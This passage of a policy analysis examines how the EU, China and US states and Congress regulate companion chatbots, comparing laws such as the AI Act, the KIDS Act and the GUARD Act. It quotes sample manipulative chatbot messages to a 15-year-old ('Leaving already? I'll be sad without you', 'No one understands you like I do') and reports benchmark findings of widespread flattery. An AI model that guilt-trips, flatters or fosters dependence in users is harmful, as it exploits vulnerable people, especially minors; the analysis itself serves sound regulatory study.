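The study's main weakness is that the records didn't include players' ages. If minors had made up a tenth of the heavy players and half of those minors had stopped, the total would have fallen by only 5%, and growth among adults could easily have hidden that drop. The study is good evidence that the rule didn't reduce heavy gaming overall, but much weaker evidence that it failed with children.

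Industry figures suggest that the stricter 2021 rule worked better. Tencent reported that minors' share of time spent on its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. In 2022, a Chinese games industry report found that more than three-quarters of young players played for under three hours a week. Both sources had an interest in showing that the rule worked, and Tencent's figure would miss minors who play on an adult relative's account.

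China's two-hour reminder for chatbots is much milder than either gaming rule, so these results are weak evidence of whether it will work. They are more relevant to California's daily limit on children's chatbot use. That limit will rely on unverified ages, whereas China could at least check players against a national identity system.

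## The European Union's rules on manipulative and addictive design

The European Union has no law in force specifically for AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted in a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Several general laws cover some of what chatbots do. In autumn 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed two more laws. Both still need approval from the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

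| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Which chatbots it covers | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | All | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 25 and 28 | In force | Those that are part of an online platform | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | All that businesses offer to consumers | Varies by country |
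| KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | Companion and general-purpose chatbots that minors can use | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | All that businesses offer to consumers | 6% of worldwide turnover |

### Manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of practices outright. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation of anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. To prove a violation of either provision, a regulator has to establish three things.

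| | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise would not have | Materially distorts it |
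| Harm | Significant harm, either caused or reasonably likely | The same |

**Method** is usually the easiest to show. A chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave is using a manipulative technique in any ordinary sense. The article covers AI systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those designed to do so. This matters because the word "purposefully" seems to require intent, which would be hard to prove when no employee wrote the message. In its non-binding guidelines on Article 5, the Commission also accepts that a system can learn manipulation from its training data or from human feedback. It expects companies not to release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Therapy Under the EU AI Act*. A company whose model had done badly in a test such as ImpactBench could not easily claim that it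 had not foreseen such behaviour.

Article 5(1)(b) protects a 15-year-old because her age makes her vulnerable. It does not list loneliness as a vulnerability, so a lonely 40-year-old would normally have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

**Distorted behaviour** can be measured, at least in part. In the farewell experiments, the most effective manipulative reply kept adults chatting only about 80 seconds longer than a neutral one, and a regulator would struggle to call that a material distortion. The case would be much stronger if a company's logs showed that a girl regularly said goodnight at 11 p.m. and was still replying at 2 a.m. to the chatbot's messages urging her to stay.

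**Significant harm** is the hardest to show. The guidelines include psychological harm, and list factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts and whether it builds up over time. One of their examples, a human-like system that simulates emotions with children and fosters unhealthy attachment, is close to a companion chatbot.

Suppose a companion app spends months pleading with a 13-year-old to stay whenever he says goodbye and telling him that his friends don't understand him, and he stops going to school. The app probably meets all three conditions. If it only chats warmly with him each evening and lets him leave, it probably meets none of them, even if he becomes very fond of it. Between these extremes, a regulator would need evidence that the chatbot's technique was likely to cause serious harm. The trials of relationship-seeking chatbots found attachment in adults, which is much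 weaker evidence.

Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, points out in Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* that Article 5 applies to all AI systems. But the threshold for violating it is so high that few chatbots are likely to meet it. Apart from Article 5, many face little more than a duty to tell users they are talking to a machine. *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act*, an analysis of the Character.AI case, argues that the act deals poorly with systems that influence people's emotions over long periods. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, also discusses manipulation and dependence as gaps in EU law.

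### The Digital Services Act and TikTok

The Digital Services Act has a lower threshold than the AI Act because a regulator doesn't have to show significant harm. Its Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions.

Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. It also bans profile-based advertising to users the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on what the general duty means. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) gives examples from the guidelines, such as making minors' accounts private by default and switching off features that can contribute to excessive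 use.

Both articles apply only to online platforms, services that store what users provide and spread it to the public. ChatGPT's answers normally go to one person, so the articles probably don't cover them. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* describes such chatbots as in a grey area. The articles apply more easily to Snapchat's My AI because it is built into a platform. Character.AI is harder to classify because it publishes characters its customers create but keeps the conversations private.

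Article 25 also does not apply to practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers, so it excludes much of the commercial manipulation it might otherwise reach.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026) wants the Commission to designate large standalone chatbots as very large search engines, and the EU to add chatbots as a separate category when it reviews the act in 2027. Designation would require the chatbots' operators to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors, under Articles 34 and 35. Articles 25 and 28 would still not apply, because they cover platforms and not search engines.

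The Commission has already used those duties against addictive design. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommendation system. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the finding. A company can reply before the Commission makes a final decision, and Galissaire still described the finding as preliminary in late September.

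Unlike a bereaved family in court, the Commission did not have to show that TikTok had made any particular child ill. It also criticised TikTok's screen-time reminders as too easy to dismiss. The same objection applies to the reminders that California's 2025 law and China's Measures require chatbots to show.

### What consumer law already forbids

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers every business that deals with consumers. It forbids misleading or aggressive practices that lead people into a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The Commission interprets that term to include a decision to keep using a free service. Using guilt to keep someone talking to a chatbot could therefore be unlawful even if the person never pays anything.

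The directive also blacklists certain practices as always unfair. These include advertisements that directly urge children to buy something, and telling a customer that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk if she doesn't buy. The second practice is fairly similar to a chatbot telling a user that it will be sad without her.

Despite this, the directive has been a weak tool against manipulative design. Each member state writes it into its own law and mostly enforces it separately, and its general tests were written long before chatbots could make emotional appeals to users.

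### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act, COM(2026) 1100, would replace the directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The official reason is to have one set of rules instead of 27 national versions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that enforcement is the more important reason, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. The Commission could then investigate practices that affect consumers across much of the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In cases that national authorities handle together, the maximum fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

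**Deceptive design.** Article 10 would forbid any trader to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would cover every business with an online interface. That would include a standalone companion app, which can escape Article 25 because its conversations are private.

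A company might still argue that a sentence in a conversation isn't part of an interface, but that argument is weaker here than under California's privacy law. The Digital Services Act defines an interface as any software, including apps, and the new ban covers both how a business designs its interface and how it operates it. A company might also rely on the word "otherwise", which suggests that manipulation counts only if it affects economic behaviour. If courts keep the Commission's broad view of a transactional decision, staying in a conversation would meet that condition.

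A new part of the act's first annex would blacklist deceptive designs as unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator wouldn't have to argue about their effect. The Commission could add to or change the list by delegated act, a faster procedure in which the Parliament and the Council can object to the text but not rewrite it. This would be useful against chatbots, whose tactics change quickly. If companies switched from guilt trips to hints that the user would miss something, the Commission could add those hints to the list. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over this power, because the EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. New York gives its attorney general a similar power to add features to the state's list.

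**Minors and vulnerable adults.** Several rules depend on what a business knows about its customer:

- It could not target advertising at someone by profiling if it knew with reasonable certainty that she was a minor.
- It could not use sensitive data, such as data about health, to target advertising at anyone.
- It could not use profiling to set personal prices for people it knew to be minors or vulnerable, if this was reasonably likely to cause harm.
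- Virtual currencies would be off by default for minors in products aimed at them or known to be used by them, until a parent approved.

The second rule is the most significant for companion chatbots because it also protects adults. If a man told a chatbot about his depression, the company could not use that to choose his advertisements. The rules on minors are weaker than they look, since a business would not have to collect extra data to identify them. The Commission leaves age checks to the KIDS Act.

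The act also changes the general test of vulnerability, which would cover age, disability, credulity and any "specific misfortune" grave enough to impair someone's judgement. A woman who turns to a companion app in the week after her husband's death would fit this last description better than any category in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act.

**Addictive features.** The Parliament called for legislation on addictive design in December 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, and the proposal includes rules on it. While preparing them, the Commission considered letting users switch such features off, switching them off by default, and banning the most harmful ones aimed at children. In early 2025 a Commission official described an off switch as a real possibility, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry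 associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. The choice matters because an off switch doesn't help people who never open the settings. Neither an off switch nor a default is much use against guilt-tripping, which is unlikely to have its own setting.

The proposal also covers AI agents that act for people, for example by buying tickets or comparing insurance. An agent that favours its maker's partners creates a different problem from a companion chatbot that pressures its user to stay. Article 10 probably matters more for companions, although Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* reported that an earlier draft contained prohibitions aimed at AI chatbots.

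### The proposed KIDS Act

The KIDS Act is more specific about companionship. News coverage focused on its age limits for social networks and video-sharing services, but Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that these are a small part of a text with more than 40 articles.

Teenagers could open their own accounts from age 15. A parent could set up a limited account for a child of 13 or 14, with at most one hour of use a day, which the parent could shorten but not extend. Children under 13 couldn't have accounts, although a parent could give them restricted access to video services designed for their age. Companies would have six months to establish existing users' ages and would then have to deactivate any account whose owner's age they couldn't determine.

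There is no equivalent minimum age for chatbots. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) asks how well this fits the way children use them. She cites a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17, in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly. Parents estimated 26%. Among AI users in that age group, 14% confided in it. Under the KIDS Act, a 12-year-old could therefore be too young for Instagram but still be allowed to confide in a chatbot.

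The Commission relies on the design of the chatbot instead. Article 14 covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes its main duties:

- **Relationships.** Providers must avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
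- **Memory.** By default, a chatbot may not use information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where this is necessary for safety.
- **Risk assessment.** Providers must assess risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, though small companies are exempt from the monitoring.
- **Chatbots inside other services.** A social network, video service or game may not activate a chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and must make it easy to opt out.

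The last duty seems to explain why Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026) reported that chatbots would be disabled by default for minors. However, ChatGPT would still work for a teenager who opens it herself.

These protections apply unless the provider has established through age assurance that a user is over 18, so adults who don't take an age check would also get the restricted version. New York's act has the same structure.

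#### Where attachment becomes dependence

The phrase "likely to create emotional dependencies" makes Article 14 much easier to use than Article 5 of the AI Act, because nobody has to show significant harm. But it is hard to decide what the phrase covers. Roeingh gives the example of a potentially harmful pattern in which a companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her and promises always to be there. He also notes that a chatbot can feel like a friend without calling itself one, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

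A provider would struggle to test this before release, because a trial like Kirk and colleagues' would be hard to run with children. Article 14 could restrict much more than declarations of love if regulators treat the attachment that moderate warmth produced in that trial as evidence of likely dependence, but it may restrict very little if they require proof that children can't stop.

A company could reasonably complain that it can't tell which reading is right. A similar complaint succeeded against California's restrictions on dark patterns. European regulators more often begin with a broad duty and explain it later, as the Commission did with its guidelines on Article 28. That approach would probably work here too, if regulators published the guidelines before imposing fines.

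Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models. This gap seems less serious. A company required to stop its chatbot from simulating relationships will have to change the training if nothing else works, and it is probably better placed than a legislator to choose the method.

The memory rule is closer to California's than to New York's. A chatbot could remember a girl's nut allergy, or that she had mentioned suicide the night before, but probably not that she struggles with fractions. However, the provider has to store what she said and have software check it to know when it matters for safety, so this rule, like New York's, does little to limit storage.

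#### Who would enforce it

The authorities responsible for the AI Act would supervise chatbots, while those responsible for the Digital Services Act would supervise social networks, video services and app stores. Both could have a role in supervising My AI, because it is a chatbot inside a social network. Data protection authorities would keep their powers over its use of personal data. Galissaire notes that this division avoids creating new institutions but makes coordination more important.

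Xinhua reports that very large online platforms would also have to show that their services are safe for children, and submit compliance plans for an independent audit before introducing relevant services or features. This would reverse the usual burden of proof. The rule would be powerful for chatbots, but it apparently wouldn't cover a standalone chatbot that doesn't count as a platform.

The Commission also has a legal reason to focus on design. Dreyer explains that judging media content for children has traditionally been left to the member states as part of cultural policy. The Commission can rely on its power over the single market when it regulates default settings, notifications and rewards. Article 14 fits this reasoning less well than a rule on autoplay, because someone has to read a conversation to decide whether the chatbot is simulating a relationship.

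### The test conversation under present and proposed law

In this example, the 15-year-old in the test conversation lives in Belgium, and the operator of her general-purpose assistant has not established that she is an adult. The second column covers current consumer and data protection law. The other two cover proposals, whose wording may change.

| Message | Present law | Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) |
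|---|---|---|---|
| "I've been thinking about you." | Probably lawful | Arguable, as a false claim that draws her back | Fairly clear, as part of a simulated relationship |
| Raising what she confided two days ago | Lawful if the operator has a valid basis for using the data | Weak | Very clear, unless her safety requires it |
| "You're the wisest person I know." | Probably lawful | Weak by itself | Weak by itself |
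| "No one understands you like I do." | Probably lawful | Arguable | Fairly clear |
| "Leaving already? I'll be sad without you." | Arguable, as pressure to keep using the service | Fairly clear | Fairly clear |
| "Subscribe so I don't forget you." | Fairly clear, as an advertisement urging a child to buy | Fairly clear | Fairly clear, because it presents payment as keeping a relationship |

Article 5 of the AI Act would almost certainly not apply to this conversation, because an hour's lost sleep is not significant harm. The Digital Services Act would probably not apply either, unless the messages came from a chatbot inside a platform such as Snapchat.

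The EU would regulate the compliment less than the other messages. Neither Article 10 nor Article 14 names flattery, so an EU regulator would have to treat it as part of a wider pattern, whereas New York's act forbids it outright.

If the operator had verified that she was 30, Article 14 would no longer apply, but Article 10 still would. In New York and California, by contrast, adults who pass an age check lose most of the protection against guilt trips. The sales pitch would be harder to challenge, though, because the current EU ban on urging people to buy protects only children.

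### Reasons and objections

The Commission's main argument for the Digital Fairness Act is economic. Its impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, including the value of time they lose. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) cites the figure with approval in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. The figure warrants some caution because it depends on how much an hour of consumers' time is worth and how much of their time they would rather have spent elsewhere.

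In its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the European Commission argues that a single age limit for accounts would replace diverging national rules and protect all children equally. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, explained the chatbot rules by saying that chatbots should no longer be able to act as minors' "human friends", which would reduce the risk of emotional dependence, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

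Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to European Digital Rights (a network of digital rights groups), welcomes the Digital Fairness Act's new prohibitions but thinks it still leaves users to do too much to protect themselves. The low use of parental controls on social media supports this concern, and there is little reason to expect tired adults to manage their own settings better late at night. Her objection is stronger against off switches than against Article 10, because Article 10 places the duty on the business.

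Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, are more concerned about the drafting. They call the act's title a misnomer because the act would replace the general law on unfair practices, which covers shops and doorstep sellers as well as apps. They find significant advances in the text but doubt that its scope is clear and its parts consistent. They also want legislators to examine how well it would protect people who use AI agents. A law that covers so much gives member states many reasons to disagree, and a dispute about doorstep selling could delay the rules on manipulative apps.

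*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the public consultation, before the act was drafted, that existing EU law already dealt with these harms. They are partly right, because consumer law could already cover some guilt trips and sales pitches. But their argument is much weaker for simulated friendship and persistent memory, which current law hardly limits.

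By contrast, OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* asks for more targeted and harmonised EU rules that don't limit access to useful tools. Article 14 would meet much of this request because it would apply across the EU and set no minimum age. OpenAI might be less happy with the memory rule, which would remove a feature that helps its assistant with schoolwork as well as one that makes it seem like a friend.

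### The next steps

The European Commission has asked for comments on the KIDS Act (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). The Parliament and the Council will each decide what they want to change in the two proposals, then negotiate a common text for each. They could narrow Article 14, add a minimum age for chatbots, or fail to agree.

The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for a law that would require businesses across the EU to redesign their interfaces. The Digital Services Act took 23 months to go from proposal to entry into force. If the Digital Fairness Act took as long, its rules would begin to apply in about October 2029, when the girl in the test conversation would be 18.

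## Other American states and Congress

Most of the other states that have regulated chatbots require less of operators than New York and California do. JCOTS counted 16 new chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, from almost 100 bills in over 30 states. California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051B followed in September and October, bringing the total to at least 18.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares 12 states' laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. All 12 require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and ten add duties towards minors. But Public Citizen classifies seven of the 11 laws enacted between 1 January and 23 June 2026 as protecting minors only from "extreme harms". About 50 other bills on its list had failed by then.

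The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. Most apply only to chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, apart from those with narrow uses such as customer service. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to word the rules so that some of their key products are exempt.

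### Four kinds of state law

| Kind of rule | Example | What decides whether an operator or developer broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable measures against manipulation | Washington's HB 2225 | How well it tried to prevent the listed behaviour |
| No chatbot for minors if it could foreseeably cause listed harms | Connecticut's SB 5 | What the chatbot is capable of |
| A duty to estimate age | Colorado's HB 1263 | Whether it used a commercially reasonable method |
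| A ban on training for manipulation | Tennessee's SB 1493 | How it trained the model |

**Washington's** act is the closest of these to California's SB 1119. From 1 January 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots manipulating minors. Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions* lists some of the techniques the act covers, including excessive praise, imitating a romance, isolating a user from friends and family, and simulating distress or guilt when the user tries to leave. The chatbot must also tell minors every hour that it isn't human, and may not contradict this.

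In the test conversation, "I'll be sad without you" clearly fits this list, and the compliment probably does too. The list does not seem to cover the reminder of what the girl confided two days ago, or a curiosity hook such as "Before you go, there's one more thing".

Washington treats violations as unfair or deceptive acts under its consumer protection law. Oregon's SB 1546 restricts fewer techniques but won't necessarily cost companies less, because it lets injured people sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

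**Connecticut's** act takes effect on the same day and covers similar techniques, but its test is much stricter. Nobody may offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" the listed interactions. California's governor vetoed AB 1064 over a similar test, fearing it would lead to a total ban for minors.

That fear seems reasonable for Connecticut too, because models flattered users so often in ImpactBench's tests that few operators could claim flattery was unforeseeable. A cautious company would exclude minors, and others would rely on the state not to enforce the wording literally. The list also includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions, so a court would have to decide whether that covers helping a girl calm down before an exam.

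**Colorado's** act requires operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Most of the other laws apply only if the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Under those laws, an operator may have no extra duties to a 13-year-old who registers as 30 and never mentions school, but in Colorado it would have to explain how it had tried to estimate her age. Georgia imposes a similar duty, but only in proportion to the risk that minors will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content.

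The term "commercially reasonable" leaves unclear whether a company can rely on software that infers age from behaviour or must also use face scans. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules under the act on 11 August, and Tobey and colleagues expect that the rules may shape how the state enforces it.

**Tennessee** has enacted SB 1493, according to Public Citizen, whose summary says the law makes it "unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative". A rule on training applies to the developer that builds the model, which is often better placed to fix the problem than the company that runs the app.

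The effect of a training rule depends heavily on whether the state must prove that the developer intended to produce manipulation. OpenAI apparently didn't mean to make GPT-4o flatter people when it trained the model on thumbs-up ratings. The state will rarely win such a case if it has to prove intent, but without that requirement, almost any training on users' ratings becomes legally risky. A training rule may also not cover a companion app that uses another company's model and writes a possessive character into the system prompt.

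### A list of features or a duty of loyalty

Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, a template for legislators, would deny minors three "human-like" features:

- simulated feelings, such as claims to be human or to have emotions or desires
- simulated relationships, including presenting the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist
- nudges to come back for emotional support or companionship

Operators would have to check ages, but could give minors and unverified users a version without these features. The attorney general could seek up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional. Minors and their parents could also sue for $100 to $750 per incident, or for their actual losses if these were higher. They could collect the $100 to $750 without proving an injury, whereas families suing under California's SB 1119 must prove one.

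North Carolina's SB 624, introduced in 2025, would impose a duty of loyalty on chatbot companies rather than regulate a list of features. It had not passed as of late June 2026. Trustees and lawyers owe a similar duty, which forbids them to put their own interests ahead of those of the people who rely on them. Under such a duty, a chatbot company could not keep a child talking for its own benefit at the child's expense.

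The model law would probably forbid four of the six messages in the test conversation. It would not cover the compliment or the use of what she had confided, because neither has to involve a claimed feeling or relationship. A duty of loyalty could cover both, along with the curiosity hook and tactics that nobody has invented yet.

It is hard to decide what the girl's interests are. Half an hour of sympathetic conversation might make her lose some sleep but also help her make up with her friend. A company would have to guess which effect a judge would give more weight. Courts blocked California's restrictions on dark patterns because they were similarly vague. A list is therefore a better basis for large fines, and a duty of loyalty would work better if a regulator first explained it with examples.

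The model law includes two limited duties of this kind. Operators must put users' safety ahead of their own interests in an emergency, and they may keep data only if doing so does not conflict with users' best interests. People are more likely to agree on what a user's interests are in these situations.

Public Citizen also recommends a transition period in which companies gradually end access for children who already use these features and accept no new child users. This is sensible, given how Replika's users reacted to a sudden change.

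### The GUARD Act

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions, even with a parent's consent. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it with support from both parties, and a committee amended it in May 2026.

The amended bill defines a companion by its behaviour. A chatbot is a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also meets one of two conditions. The first is that it shows persistent affection or responds to a user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. The general-purpose assistant in the test conversation would probably meet this definition. Its operator could remove the affectionate behaviour from the version for unverified users, which would let the girl keep using it for chemistry.

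Companies would have to verify that each user of an AI companion was an adult, and asking for a date of birth would not be enough. Only the original version of the bill required age checks for all chatbot users, though Protzmann writes that the amended version does too. Other chatbots would face lighter rules. These chatbots would have to disclose that they are AI at the start of each conversation, and could not claim to be human or a licensed professional.

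The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, ten times New York's. The bill would also create criminal offences for companies that knowingly or recklessly make available a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to harm themselves.

The bill would take effect 180 days after becoming law, and companies would then have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Public Citizen warns against this kind of sudden loss. The Supreme Court's ruling on pornography sites would also give the age checks little support.

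### The CHATBOT Act

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would leave most decisions to parents. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced it in April with two colleagues. As introduced, the bill would require a parent-controlled family account for children under 13 and a parent's consent for teenagers to open an account.

Through a family account, parents could limit time, turn off notifications and rewards, and decide how long the chatbot remembered what their child said. Each setting would start at its most protective level and stay there if a parent consented to a teenager's account but didn't set up a family account. As under California's SB 1119, the protections would hold even if the parent did nothing more.

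The April text doesn't forbid chatbots from flattering users or claiming to have feelings, so a chatbot could still tell a girl that nobody else understood her, even if her parent had approved the account. It also covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, which apparently excludes Snapchat's My AI.

Parents with a family account could read a full record of their child's conversations. That might alert some of them to a crisis, but it would also deter teenagers from asking about things they can't discuss at home. McBain and colleagues found that most young people who had sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody.

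Digital rights and free-market groups both object to the bill. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) presents the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections. Its title is partly fair. Parents could relax the settings, but they could not let a 16-year-old open an account without asking them first, and a teenager whose parents never responded would get no account.

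Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* warns that companies would have to collect more sensitive data and raises concerns about age verification. The April text says that it does not require companies to verify age or collect extra data about it. But a company would be liable if the circumstances implied that a user was a minor, and would have to make reasonable efforts to confirm that the person consenting was a parent. Many companies would probably collect more data to be safe.

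State legislators have shown little enthusiasm for letting parents override limits on manipulative features. Public Citizen's tracker lists 12 bills that would have allowed it, and none had become law by late June.

### Where the federal bills stand

The GUARD Act reached the Senate calendar in May, and the Commerce Committee unanimously approved an amended CHATBOT Act in August. Neither bill is known to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, the CHATBOT Act would require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from sharing obscene content with minors or materially assisting suicide.

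At the same session, the committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, which is closer to the New York and California laws because it would limit manipulative design directly. It would also ban advertising to minors through chatbots. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee removed from the bill a right for individuals to sue.

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. In July, Duball (2026) counted only 33 days left in the year on which both chambers were due to sit (*Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). By then the House had passed its own children's online safety bill, but a competing Senate measure made the House bill's future uncertain, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

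### Whether Washington could displace the state laws

A federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. The GUARD Act would preserve any state law that protects users at least as well as it does.

The CHATBOT Act is less clear. The April text overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states give greater protection to "children". But it defines children as people under 13, so this clause would not protect New York's rules for a 15-year-old. A company could argue that New York's act, which parents can't waive, conflicts with a federal law that puts parents in charge. The state could answer that a company can obey both laws by leaving out the features New York forbids. The state's argument seems stronger, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding teenagers to the clause.

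President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. He can order federal officials to challenge state laws in court, but he can't repeal them. JCOTS notes that the order exempts "child safety protections", and that several states concentrated on minors for that reason. The exemption is less help to rules that also protect adults, such as Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human to any user.

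A deal in Congress would be a greater threat to state chatbot rules. In June the White House offered to support federal online safety laws if Congress also blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). The resulting law could override every state's chatbot rules unless it exempted them. No such deal is known to have passed.

### The case against bans and age checks

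Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that lawmakers are copying failed social media policies. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, she opposes age checks for all users, bans for all minors and time limits set by law. She recommends parental controls, research and targeted safeguards, including for conversations about suicide.

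Instead of age checks, she wants Congress to require phones and computers to offer an optional "child flag". A parent would turn it on once, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child. This is much better for adults' privacy than collecting their identity documents. But it would protect only children whose parents turned it on, and blocking restricted content wouldn't change how a chatbot speaks to a child. Legislators could fix the chatbot problem by requiring a less manipulative version of the chatbot whenever the flag was on.

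Her objection to complete bans applies to very few proposals. Of the more than 80 entries on Public Citizen's tracker, only a failed Minnesota bill was described as preventing minors from accessing chatbots. The GUARD Act would bar minors from companion chatbots but let them use others. The objection is stronger against Connecticut's law, which may lead companies to exclude minors though it doesn't require this.

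Ambrose also warns against "scapegoating" sycophancy and against a "narrative" of addiction. The evidence partly supports her, since no trial has isolated the effect of flattery on dependence or shown that chatbots addict teenagers. But flattery can distort people's decisions without addicting them, which is a reason to limit it. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people rarely noticed the flattery and usually followed the recommendation that came with it.

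Different state laws make compliance harder. A company that operates nationally has to reconcile Washington's hourly notices with notices every three hours elsewhere, and Connecticut's capability test with other states' requirements to take reasonable measures. It could follow the strictest rule everywhere, but then one legislature's choices would apply to children in every state.

### Recalls and proof of safety

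In a brief for Brookings, Gaia Bernstein calls for much stronger regulation. She describes three layers of harm from companion chatbots: missing safeguards, addictive design and damage to social skills. She says most legislation deals only with the first, and Public Citizen's classification of the laws enacted by June broadly supports this claim.

She proposes treating companion chatbots as a public health matter, as governments do with medicines. Companies would have to show that a new chatbot was safe before releasing it, and regulators could recall those already on the market. Most recalls of other products are voluntary, but she argues that companies are more careful when regulators have the power to order a recall.

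The comparison with medicines is useful because it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the logs and can run the tests. Regulators also don't have to wait for a bereaved family to prove causation. However, medicines regulators know roughly what a successful trial looks like, whereas emotional dependence has no agreed measure and a trial on 13-year-olds is unlikely. A company might therefore be unable to prove that a safe product is safe, and a recall could become a ban lasting years.

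Bernstein's brief also overstates some of the evidence. It says that research "found that heavy, long-term use increases loneliness", citing a paper on ChatGPT by OpenAI and MIT researchers. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so their results can't show that it causes loneliness.

A narrower version would be easier to apply. A regulator could recall a chatbot for a testable defect, such as pleading with minors who say goodbye, and let it return once the company had fixed the problem. The wellness app Flourish already seems to avoid this defect. The regulator would need to phase in the recall for children who already depended on the chatbot, much as doctors taper some medicines.
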